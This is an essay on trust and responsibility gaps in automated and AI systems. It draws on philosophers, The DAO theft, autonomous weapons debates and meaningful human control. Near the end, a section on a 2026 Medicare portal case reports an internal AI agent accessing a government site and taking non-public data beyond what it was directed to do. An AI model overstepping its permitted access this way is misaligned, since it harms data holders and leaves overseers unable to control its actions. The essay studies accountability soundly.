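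Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, defend the Commission's term by treating trust in AI and trust in people as separate but related notions. Both require reliability plus something ethical, and both matter when people are vulnerable and uncertain about what will happen. The ethical part may be good will or a sense of obligation in people, whereas in AI it consists of features such as fairness and transparency.

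Zanotti and colleagues' main example is software that detects skin cancer. It may match doctors in tests but perform worse on dark skin if its training data contained few examples of it. They conclude that reliability is not enough. Ryan could answer that such software is unreliable for patients with dark skin. This answer works less well for transparency, because software could be right about every patient and still give none of them an explanation.

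Zanotti and colleagues also reply to the worry about responsibility. If people stretched "reliable" to include ethics, they might treat fairness as a technical specification for designers to meet, and this too could take responsibility away from humans.

*Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) places advanced AI systems between people and objects on a spectrum of trust. A driverless car may have to swerve towards one pedestrian or another, so its passengers depend on it for morally sound decisions as well as a safe trip. High stakes alone don't turn dependence into trust, since people don't feel betrayed by a dam that bursts, even if it drowns a town. Donati relies more on these systems' ability to assess a situation before acting, which is how she distinguishes an autonomous weapon from a landmine. That ability does make the car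 different from a dam, but it doesn't show that the car could answer for its choice.

Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "trust". The thesis that automation cannot fully replace trust depends on a demanding sense of the word, in which the trusted party can answer to the person who trusts it. None of these writers argues that today's AI systems owe anyone an apology. The thesis would be much less interesting in Nguyen's sense of trust, because people could automate everything and still trust the machines as they trust the floor.

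### Systems and audits

In a 1968 book, translated as part of *Trust and Power* (1979), the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann had already argued that trust lets people act when the future is too complicated to work out. In modern societies, they need to trust systems too large for anyone to know well, such as money and expert knowledge, as well as the people they know. A shopkeeper can accept a banknote without having an opinion about the honesty of the central bank's governor. She expects the next person to accept it from her because people always have, though she has hardly any way to check whether she is right. Luhmann noted that people who trust a system also trust its internal controls, even if they could not describe them.

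By Baier's standard, trust in a currency is mostly reliance, since a currency has no good will. But some of the controls are people with discretion, such as bank inspectors, who can let others down and be asked why.

O'Neill criticised controls of this kind in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. British public services had adopted targets, league tables and audits to make professionals more accountable. O'Neill warned that these measures can distort the work they are meant to improve, because teachers and doctors start to focus on whatever inspectors count and answer to regulators more than to pupils and patients. An audit can then replace trust without giving people good grounds for it, since a good score shows that someone met the target, which may be poor evidence of competence or honesty.

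Suppose the treasurer's company required its clerks to call suppliers to confirm every new account number, and judged the clerks by how many calls they made. A hurried clerk could dial the number in the email announcing the change. An auditor would find forty calls for forty changes, although one of those calls had gone to the fraudster who sent the email.

O'Neill wanted checks by people with enough independence and expertise to judge the work itself, and she cared more about placing trust well than about increasing it. Her evidence came largely from British public services and can't settle how often audits do more harm than good, since some audits expose people whom patients would have been wrong to trust. According to *Baier's Hume*, Baier warned that trust can dwindle into constant vigilance and testing, or grow out of proportion because people fear that any check would be an insult.

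### Who checks the checks?

O'Neill's lectures also contain a more general argument. She said that a guarantee is useless unless it leads back to a source people trust, and that making the chain of guarantees longer doesn't help if it never reaches one. The regress argument can be set out like this:

1. A check can replace trust in a person or a machine only if someone relies on the check.
2. Either something else checks that check, or nothing does.
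3. No chain of checks goes on for ever.
4. So at some point, someone relies on something that nothing else checks.

If checks formed a circle instead of a chain, for example with a board supervising an auditor who also examined the board, no one would check whether the two were colluding. Someone would therefore have to rely on the pair.

This is hard to deny, but the conclusion is only about reliance. Anyone who says that trust moves and never disappears has to show that the chain ends in something people trust, not just rely on. *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that a basic kind of trust comes before the ability to form justified beliefs at all. But people have this trust in their senses and surroundings as well as in each other, so the chain could end in the treasurer's own eyesight rather than in anyone who could betray her.

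An opponent can therefore reply that relying on a well-tested check is not trust in the moral sense. The treasurer relies on her calculator, and if it gave a wrong total she would be annoyed and buy another. If every chain ended in something like a calculator, procedures could replace trust completely and leave only reliance.

How good this reply is depends on who did the testing. If she has compared the calculator with hundreds of sums done by hand, she doesn't need to take anyone's word that it works. But she didn't test the payment agent or the program that checks it. She has a report from a firm that wanted to sell her the agent, and perhaps a certificate from an auditor. The people at either firm could have lied to her or cut corners, and would owe her an explanation if they had. She can't avoid relying on these people by reading the agent's log, partly because, according to a formal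 result, a system's own record may not show whether it has left its goal.

If she says she trusts neither firm and counts only on their fear of a lawsuit, as Baier's shoppers count on the guards, then she is trusting the courts instead. Firms fear a lawsuit only if judges are competent and can't be bought. So the regress argument seems to show that using any procedure too complicated for its user to test still requires some trust in people.

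It doesn't show that the amount of trust stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 payments in 1,000 would go to the wrong account, and that calling the supplier catches nine of those 10, leaving one. If an auditor then catches nine in ten of the remaining errors before the money leaves, only one payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong account. The treasurer still depends on both people, but if the auditor did nothing all year, the rate would rise only to one in 1,000.

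This calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently. If the fraudster has also changed the phone number in the supplier's record, the caller and the auditor may both ring him, in which case the second check adds almost nothing. Adding checks therefore reduces reliance on any one person only if the checks don't all use the same source of information.

### The DAO

The designers of cryptocurrencies hoped to avoid depending on anyone in particular by having thousands of computers check one another's records. Ethereum, a shared ledger of this kind that started in 2015, can also run programs that hold and send its currency, ether. In spring 2016, a group at the German start-up Slock.it launched The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation"), an investment fund that was such a program.

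Investors sent ether to the program and received tokens that let them vote on what the fund should finance. The program would then pay out according to the votes, so there was no manager who could steal the money. Investors put in about 12 million ether, worth around $150 million at the time. Under the published terms, the code took precedence over any description of it in words. Even so, the fund had human "curators", well-known members of the Ethereum community who decided which addresses could receive money.

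An investor who disagreed with the others could split off and take her share to a new fund. The program sent her share before reducing her balance to zero. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited this order with a program that requested the same share again each time ether arrived. The DAO kept sending it because the balance had not yet changed. The attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, worth roughly $50 million.

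The rules for new funds kept the attacker from withdrawing this ether for about a month, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue. Developers first proposed freezing the ether, but dropped the plan when researchers found it would open the network to attack. They then wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the ether to a program from which investors could reclaim it. In an informal poll that weighted votes by ether held, about 87 per cent of the vote favoured this, although most holders didn't take part. Nobody could force the owners of the network's computers to install the new version, but most did, and the change took effect on 20 July.

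A minority kept running the old software, and their ledger, which left the withdrawals in place, became known as Ethereum Classic. They argued that the investors had accepted the code as their contract, and that someone who used the code as written had broken no agreement. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, made the same argument. Many in the minority worried more about the precedent than about this one theft. If a majority could rewrite the ledger for victims it sympathised with, every user would depend on the good will of the majority and of the developers advising it, much as customers depend on a bank. Supporters of the reversal replied that no investor had knowingly agreed to such a withdrawal, and that it was wrong to let a thief keep the money for the sake of a principle.

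Poor code could explain the whole affair. Programmers can prevent this flaw by having the program update the balance before it sends the money, and researchers had publicly called for a pause in May because of other weaknesses in the fund's design. Other programs on Ethereum have since held much larger sums for years. A better-written fund might never have needed rescuing, so the theft alone doesn't show that trust is impossible to remove.

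But the investors would have been trusting people even if the code had been sound. Few of them could have judged it themselves, so they relied on the people who wrote and reviewed it. Five days before the attack, one of Slock.it's founders assured them that a newly discovered flaw of this type put none of the fund's money at risk. He was wrong, but even if better code had made him right, the investors would still have been trusting him to have checked.

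Calling the code poor also means comparing it with something outside the code, such as what its programmers intended or what investors expected. The program carried out its instructions exactly, and nothing in them distinguished a theft from a withdrawal. People had to make that distinction, and each owner of a computer on the network then had to choose which software to run. The code did not make that choice for them, so they had to justify either overriding the agreed terms by installing the new version or leaving the ether with the attacker by refusing it.

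Ethereum Classic came closer to replacing trust with reliance. Its users depended on nobody finding it worthwhile to take over most of the network's computing power. In 2019 and 2020, attackers gained that majority and rewrote recent transactions to spend the same coins twice. The people who lost money had relied on other people's incentives, as Kant's neighbours relied on his habits, and nobody had promised them those incentives would last.

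## Who answers when a machine learns its own behaviour (from 2004)

Anyone who could read The DAO's program could find the instruction that sent out the money too soon, and then ask who had written it. But nobody wrote a rule telling the treasurer's agent to act on an email about new bank details. It treats emails as it does because a firm trained it on enormous amounts of text, and even that firm would struggle to say which part of the training led it to change the supplier's record. Some philosophers conclude that when machines like this do harm, there may be nobody responsible for it.

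The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had raised a milder worry in 1996, when she warned that computers were weakening accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who include Nissenbaum, list the four barriers to accountability she described. One is the problem of "many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In the other three, developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and firms own their software while avoiding liability for what it does.

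In all four cases, someone ought to answer. If a clinic tells a patient that the computer lost her results, somebody still chose that computer, and with enough effort she might find out who. Nissenbaum could therefore hope that clearer standards of care and stricter liability for software makers would restore accountability.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create a worse problem, because there may be nobody who is responsible for what they do. He starts with ordinary objects such as candles. If a candle in normal use burns down a house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users have control because they know what to expect, either from instructions or, with candles, from common knowledge. Sometimes nobody has enough control. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into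 a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

If the rover learns from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole, the operator did not command it to do so. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars. Matthias gives similar examples of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, and a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child.

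The argument behind these examples is roughly this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, and she lacks that control if she can't predict its behaviour.
2. The makers of a learning machine can't predict what it will do, because its surroundings keep changing it.
3. Its users can't predict this either, and often can't supervise it.
4. The machine itself isn't responsible.
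5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Matthias doesn't think people will give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work. He concludes that people have to find a moral and legal way to deal with the gap.

His case against holding the makers responsible comes from engineering. Older expert systems store their knowledge as written rules, which an engineer can read and correct. A neural network stores its knowledge as a mass of numbers, so people can learn what it does only by testing it. If it goes on learning after the tests, the test results go out of date. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its makers can't promise to remove them.

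Users also have trouble checking a machine that is faster than they are or has more information. Matthias mentions a program that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. An expert could check every diagnosis, but the program is needed only where there is no expert.

Some of this fits current AI agents only loosely. Most agents' networks don't change during use, although the agents can keep notes, and they respond to whatever they read. The €60,000 payment depended on an email that nobody at the software firm had seen. Firms also test their agents heavily, so they usually know how often an agent goes wrong, but not when it will happen.

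Matthias thinks that sort of knowledge is no help. He writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly, that doesn't guarantee anything about a particular lift. His position amounts to the strict view, shared by Zimmerman and Vargas, of what a person must know before she can be to blame. Matthias takes his notion of control partly from John Martin Fischer, who accepts much vaguer foresight. On Fischer's view, a firm that knows its lifts will occasionally strand people may well be to blame when one does. Matthias admits in a footnote that the firm could be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but it may be the main one for someone who switches on a payment agent and leaves it running for months.

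Matthias also applies the premise about control too broadly. He says he will mostly treat moral responsibility and legal liability together, but people are often liable for things they couldn't control, which is why they buy insurance. They may also have to answer for such things. Duff's driver, whose steering failed, still owes the owner of the parked car an explanation. So Matthias's argument supports the claim that sometimes nobody is to blame much better than the claim that sometimes nobody has to answer for what happened.

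### Sparrow's killer robot

Matthias hardly discusses whether the machine could be responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, considers both the machine and the people around it. He imagines an aircraft directed by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The AI has correctly identified the surrender, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead.

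The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and the weapon may have learned a great deal since it left them. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

A commanding officer who sends out an autonomous weapon accepts a risk, just as she does when she orders artillery fire that might land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for the weapons that existed when he wrote. But a shell doesn't choose where it lands, and the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair he thinks it is to punish the officer for its choices.

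Sparrow argues that the machine itself can be responsible only if people can punish it, which means making it suffer. The suffering would have to be real enough that people would feel they had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever be able to suffer in this way. If they could, they would be moral persons, and an army that had built them to spare its soldiers would still be risking the lives of moral persons.

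Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons. He argues that they owe even their enemies someone who can be responsible for killing them, and that the relatives of the dead deserve to know who did it and why. He doesn't think requiring a human to approve every attack will help for long, because battles are becoming too fast for people to make the decisions.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who decide for themselves what to do but can't fully understand what is wrong with it. The comparison can also be used to argue against him. If a commander sends a twelve-year-old into a village with a rifle, most people would blame him for the deaths as well as for recruiting the child, even though he didn't choose the victims. His lack of control over the child is part of what he did wrong. Sparrow accepts in a note that other people can share responsibility for what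 an autonomous agent does, so the weapon's independence doesn't automatically clear the officer.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for the answer in the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among the people who give, pass on and carry out orders. This is a good way to find out who had which duty, but it leaves no one to blame if everyone did their duty and the aircraft still bombed the prisoners.

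*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects this whole account as incoherent and denies that autonomous weapons are a moral problem in principle. The objection is understandable. If the aircraft really decides to kill, it is odd to say that it bears no responsibility for the decision, and if it only carries out a very complicated program, the decision belongs to people. But children fall between these two cases, because they make their own decisions without being fully responsible for them. This doesn't show that any machine is in the same position, and Sparrow leaves open how autonomous existing weapons are.

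### Denying the gap

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no special responsibility gap. People hold someone responsible by blaming them, but also by asking for reasons, demanding improvements and changing how they deal with that person in future. Most of these responses are still available after a machine has done harm. The treasurer's board can ask her why she chose the agent and insist on telephone checks from now on, even if nobody deserves blame.

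Matthias could agree with all of this and still object. If blame is sometimes appropriate after a harm, and a machine's involvement means that nobody deserves it, something is missing, even if the board has plenty of other things to do. Tigard's reply works best for people who mainly want explanations and repairs. Someone whose brother died while surrendering may want more. John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016, and worried that people who want to punish somebody, but can find nobody who deserves it, may pick a scapegoat.

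In 2022 Peter Königs asked those who worry about responsibility gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would be bad. He was less concerned with showing that they never occur. A company that has to pay for every wrong payment has a reason to be careful whether or not anyone blames it, which weakens the common worry that people who can't be blamed will stop being careful. If the agent also makes fewer mistakes than the treasurer did, suppliers may be better off overall.

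Money doesn't replace an explanation, though. A supplier who receives his €60,000 without being told what happened can't tell whether it will happen again next month. Königs could say that the company can explain why it uses the agent and what it has changed. That seems right, but then his optimism depends on somebody still having to answer for what the agent does.

### Several gaps instead of one

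Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) think that people on both sides have been arguing about several problems at once. They separate four:

| Gap | What is missing | In the treasurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and the money still went to a stranger |
| Moral accountability | People who understand what happened well enough to explain it to those it affected | She can't tell the supplier why the agent believed the email |
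| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public decision to citizens | It would arise if she worked for a city council |
| Active responsibility | People who know what their duties are and want to meet them | The IT department thinks fraud is her problem, and she thinks it is theirs |

Different measures help with different gaps. Software that shows why it made a payment would help the treasurer explain it, but wouldn't make anybody guilty. Training might make the IT department aware of its duties. A law could oblige a council to give reasons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting any single technical or legal fix to close every gap, and propose meaningful human control as a more comprehensive approach.

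A critic can say that this only moves the difficulty into the first row, since one wrong payment in ten thousand would still be nobody's fault even if everybody understood the agent, explained it well and did their duty. That is true, but much less alarming than Matthias made it sound, because people already live with accidents that are nobody's fault. They find it hard to accept an accident that nobody will explain or do anything about, and those problems are in the other three rows.

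### Answering without being at fault

In 1976 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people tell him, rightly, that he isn't to blame. But because he was the one who did it, he feels something a bystander doesn't, which Williams called agent-regret. People would think less of him if he got over it too quickly.

Trystan Goetze (2022) uses this idea to argue that computing professionals ought to take responsibility for harm done by the systems they design, even if they aren't to blame for it. He thinks they are morally entangled with those systems, somewhat as parents are with what their children do. On this view, a designer who disclaims responsibility because the model learned the behaviour by itself would resemble a driver who leaves the scene of an accident because he wasn't at fault.

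The lorry driver, however, was alone at the wheel, while an engineer who tuned one part of a model that thousands of companies use is only remotely connected to the €60,000. If she ought to feel entangled with every wrong payment, the duty will be very demanding. If the duty weakens with distance, it may be very weak in large firms, which make most of these systems. Goetze's argument is more convincing for the people who lead a project than for everyone who contributed code to it.

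Maximilian Kiener proposed in 2022 that people can take responsibility for what an AI has done by saying so, roughly as they can give consent or make a promise. He thinks they can take on answerability this way, even after the harm has happened. He rejects an earlier proposal in which a commander would accept in advance that she was liable to blame and punishment for whatever her autonomous weapons did.

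This avoids the strange idea that an innocent officer can come to deserve prison by volunteering for it. But if no one volunteers to answer for a wrong payment, Kiener's proposal alone doesn't give the supplier anyone to ask. Under the earlier argument about following procedures, the treasurer has to answer at least for choosing the agent and keeping it running, whether or not she offers to.

The treasurer may also be unable to explain what the agent did. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if nobody understands how an AI reached a result, a person standing between it and the public can't justify the result either. At best, that person can explain why they or others used the system. This limits the responsibility anyone can take on by declaring it. The treasurer can defend the decision to use the agent, admit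 that the payment was wrong and put it right, but she can't explain why the agent treated the email as genuine.

The law can make someone pay without finding fault, as Nissenbaum wanted. Lawyers call this strict liability, and often regard it as a practical device with little to do with justice. Tilley (2022) disagrees in *Just Strict Liability*, arguing that a person who hands a task like driving to a machine gives up the chance to take care of others herself, and that this is a kind of wrong even if the machine is efficient and safe. That is hard to accept when the machine is clearly the better driver. Someone with poor eyesight who buys a driverless car is arguably taking more care of pedestrians. It still seems fair that the owner should pay when the car hits one of them, because she benefits from it, but that reason doesn't require her to have wronged anybody.

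### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher went further in 2022 and argued that some responsibility gaps are worth having. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option seriously wrongs someone. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may choose as well as anyone could and still be troubled by it for years. If a machine chose, nobody would have to bear that burden. Danaher treats this as a benefit to weigh against the drawbacks, not as a reason to delegate everything.

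Somebody would still have to decide how the machine chooses. If a hospital committee tells it to prefer the patient with more years to live, the committee has made the tragic choice in advance for hundreds of people it will never meet. That may be easier to bear than choosing at a bedside, and perhaps easier to do well, so Danaher could be right that the machine would spare the doctor guilt. But the family of the patient who died will want to know why, and the hospital would still have to explain. "The machine chose" is the sort of answer that sent callers in circles in Davies's accountability sinks.

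### Too many people to ask

In later work, Kiener argues that there is usually an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. On this view, the treasurer, her board, the IT department and the outside firms may all be responsible for a wrong payment, and the practical difficulty is deciding what to expect of each.

This describes most real cases better than a story about a lone programmer and a lone officer. It may also explain why there seems to be a gap in responsibility. A supplier whom everyone refers to someone else may conclude that nobody is responsible, as in what Arendt called rule by nobody.

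But many people may have to answer for a harm without any of them deserving much blame. Their faults may add up to less than the harm, as Thompson admitted about large organisations. Matthias and Kiener can therefore both be right about the same payment, if Matthias is counting the people to blame and Kiener is counting the people who must answer for it.

### Making the machine responsible

Another way to fill the gap is to hold the AI system itself responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign when it is useful, without first asking whether a machine is conscious or rational. On this view, the bundle can be split, so a machine could have the duty to pay for the damage it does without having the right to vote.

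Leibo and colleagues take their main example from maritime law. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind several companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If nobody appears to defend it, the court can sell it to pay the claim. The court can do this without believing that the ship is capable of remorse. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent caused a loss, a court could seize its funds or stop its software.

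A simpler rule would require every AI system to have a human or corporate owner who answers for it. Leibo and colleagues think this would often fail, because owners die, hide or say they couldn't have foreseen what the system would do. That excuse seems the easiest to deal with, since a legislature could rule it out by imposing strict liability. Owners who can't be found are a more serious problem, and the comparison with ships is useful there.

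The comparison with a ship is weaker in other ways. A ship can be in only one harbour, while software can be copied, so a court might arrest one copy while the others kept running. A ship is also worth a lot of money, but an agent might have very little. If an agent's liability were limited to the money in its own account, a dishonest firm could give it €500, let it handle millions and avoid further liability when something went wrong. A law on AI personhood would have to require adequate funds or insurance, which people would still have to provide.

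Money aside, critics doubt that a machine can answer for anything. According to Buddeberg, most philosophers working on the question think that AI systems can't bear responsibility, because they lack freedom, the right kind of intentions and the ability to act for reasons. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant stress in a 2024 paper that such systems aren't vulnerable to others' anger or disappointment in the way people are. Sparrow makes a similar point about punishment, arguing that taking an agent's money would compensate its victims, but that there is no good reason to think the agent would mind.

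Leibo and colleagues would probably ask what practical difference this makes. One difference is that people who answer for a harm can be moved by what they hear, and may do more than a court requires. An arrested ship can't explain why the lookout was asleep, but an AI system could produce an explanation. Tigard has proposed that designers build systems that respond when users ask for one. Walton (2026) replies in the preprint *The Decision No One Authored* that building a system to explain its output doesn't make it the one who must answer for people acting on that output.

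Walton also argues that holding a machine responsible would not relieve anyone else of responsibility. Even if an AI system could one day answer for its own acts as well as any person, the treasurer would still have to answer for her decision to let it make payments. In the same way, two people can both be answerable for a theft when one committed it and the other gave him the keys.

### The Medicare portal

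A case from 2026 tests these positions better than imaginary rovers, because people had to answer for it in public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the events from messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It took both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

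On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. In his opening statement, he said that the company's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which quotes the Guardian. He went on to say that this should not have happened and that OpenAI should have handled its response better, and he apologised. Without those admissions, his first remark could have been read as blaming the machine.

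When members asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers, he accepted that it should have. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and so had tried to contact technical staff at the other end. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that he called the breach accidental, and that the company said the agent had reached no personal health records.

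The government acknowledged less about its own role. In November it agreed to all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, which include making AI companies report such incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the recommendations but not the findings, so Australians don't know whether the reviewers thought anyone was at fault. This is a public accountability gap in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's sense, but it results from the government not publishing the findings rather than from any machine's behaviour.

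Matthias's argument applies at most to the access itself. OpenAI had asked for research on medical spending, and there is no sign that anyone there foresaw what the agent would do that morning. But the company chose to run it without the usual safeguards. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't, and that this had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. The alarm may not stop an agent in time, but it shows that closer supervision was possible, so the lack of it in June was OpenAI's decision rather than an unavoidable result of using a learning machine.

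The delays are easier to judge because the agent played no part in them. People let four weeks pass between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email, and left the inbox unread, when they could have chosen otherwise. Kwon's account of staff who saw only a technical problem is a good example of the active responsibility gap, in which people don't recognise a duty they have.

There were also many parties to ask, as Kiener's later work would predict: the team that ran the test, the security staff, the executives, and the agency whose portal had a weakness and whose inbox nobody read that day. The committee still got an answer, because one company had clearly run the agent and sent a representative. Danaher's argument doesn't apply, because nobody faced a tragic choice. Legal personhood for the agent wouldn't have helped either, since its owner was easy to find and OpenAI was the one to answer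 the committee's questions about the delay.

Kwon's evidence also shows the problem with leaving answerability to volunteers. He took responsibility after the event, as Kiener says people can, and seems to have done it fairly well. But Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, declined to appear. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that it was up to them whether to report such breaches, and that they would welcome a law about it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, it would still have owed Australians an explanation, but they wouldn't have known to ask for one, and there might have been no hearing.

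Liability for the breach was unclear. In September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an inquiry would look at whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* later reported that the agent's access had broken no current law. The federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

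One option the government is considering is an offence of failing to prevent an AI model from doing such things. A court would then consider what precautions the company had taken, and could convict without proof that anyone had predicted the agent's behaviour. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". Taken literally, that would punish even a company that had taken every reasonable precaution. The plans also offer some protection from penalties to companies that report quickly.

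## When a human sign-off carries responsibility (from 2013)

Responsibility for what a machine did is easier to assign if a person approved it. Companies and governments therefore often have someone sign off an automated decision before it takes effect, as the treasurer does for a dozen payments a month. But a signature doesn't show whether the signer understood the payment and could have stopped it, or had only four seconds and no way to find out what she was signing. Campaigners against autonomous weapons were among the first to look for a way to distinguish these cases.

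### Meaningful human control

In 2012 a US Department of Defense directive required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls this arguably the first official reference to human control. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". It wanted people, not computers, to control decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. "Meaningful" is meant to exclude an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

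Scholars and diplomats widely adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" but had no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may fail the first condition, because she may see every reason to help an injured person in the street and still be unable to go out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, so they apply both conditions to the people and the machine together.

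The requirement about reasons becomes the tracking condition, under which the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing for tracking therefore requires changing the relevant fact and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes too.

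The treasurer's agent may have a similar fault. For years it pays the right accounts by comparing names, order numbers and letterheads, which genuine suppliers get right. The treasurer's reason for paying a supplier is that the company owes it money. When a forged email replaces the supplier's account number with a stranger's, she has no such reason to pay that account, but the agent pays it anyway. So the agent doesn't track her reasons when bank details change, although it may track them well when an invoice arrives twice.

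The reasons a system should track may be those of designers or legislators, not the treasurer's wishes. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that they must be good reasons rather than whatever motivates the person in charge. An agent that helped the treasurer pay her brother's fictitious company would respond perfectly to her motives but not to good reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an AI agent can track someone's immediate reasons and fail to track more distant ones. If she tells it to clear all invoices by Friday, it may do so in a way that defeats the purpose of settling the company's debts.

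The requirement that the process be the person's own becomes the tracing condition, which says that what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who helps design or run it, understands what it can do, and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. By the same reasoning, John is to blame for the treadmill accident because he threw away the booklet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to several people. A pilot should check beforehand that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check. If he did his part and they neglected theirs, they may be responsible for an accident.

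In the treasurer's case, responsibility may not trace back to anyone. She knows she must answer to the board, but she has little idea how the agent decides that an email is genuine. The firm that sold the agent understands the software better, but has never seen how her suppliers announce a new account. She could easily improve matters by sending the agent twenty forged emails before giving it access to the bank, and counting how many it acts on. She still wouldn't know why it acted on them. But it seems reasonable to require only that someone know how the agent tends to fail, because dog owners are held responsible for their dogs without understanding them any better than that.

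Neither condition requires a confirmation, so a payment can be under meaningful human control although nobody approved it. The treasurer's approval also doesn't guarantee that a payment meets either condition. Some writers on weapons do require a human decision each time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite O'Connell and Asaro, who insist that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it starts, whereas Roorda thinks that NATO's procedures for planning attacks can be enough.

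Governments have endorsed human control of autonomous weapons more readily than they have bound themselves to it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a United Nations group of government experts, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objects that the drafters deleted a requirement that the weapons' effects be traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them. The experts agreed on a final version in September 2026, but Austria complained that it had lost important paragraphs, according to a transcript of preparations for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On 21 November, that conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument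 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

### The nearest person

When an automated system fails, people may blame the human operator even if nobody had meaningful control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for the failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

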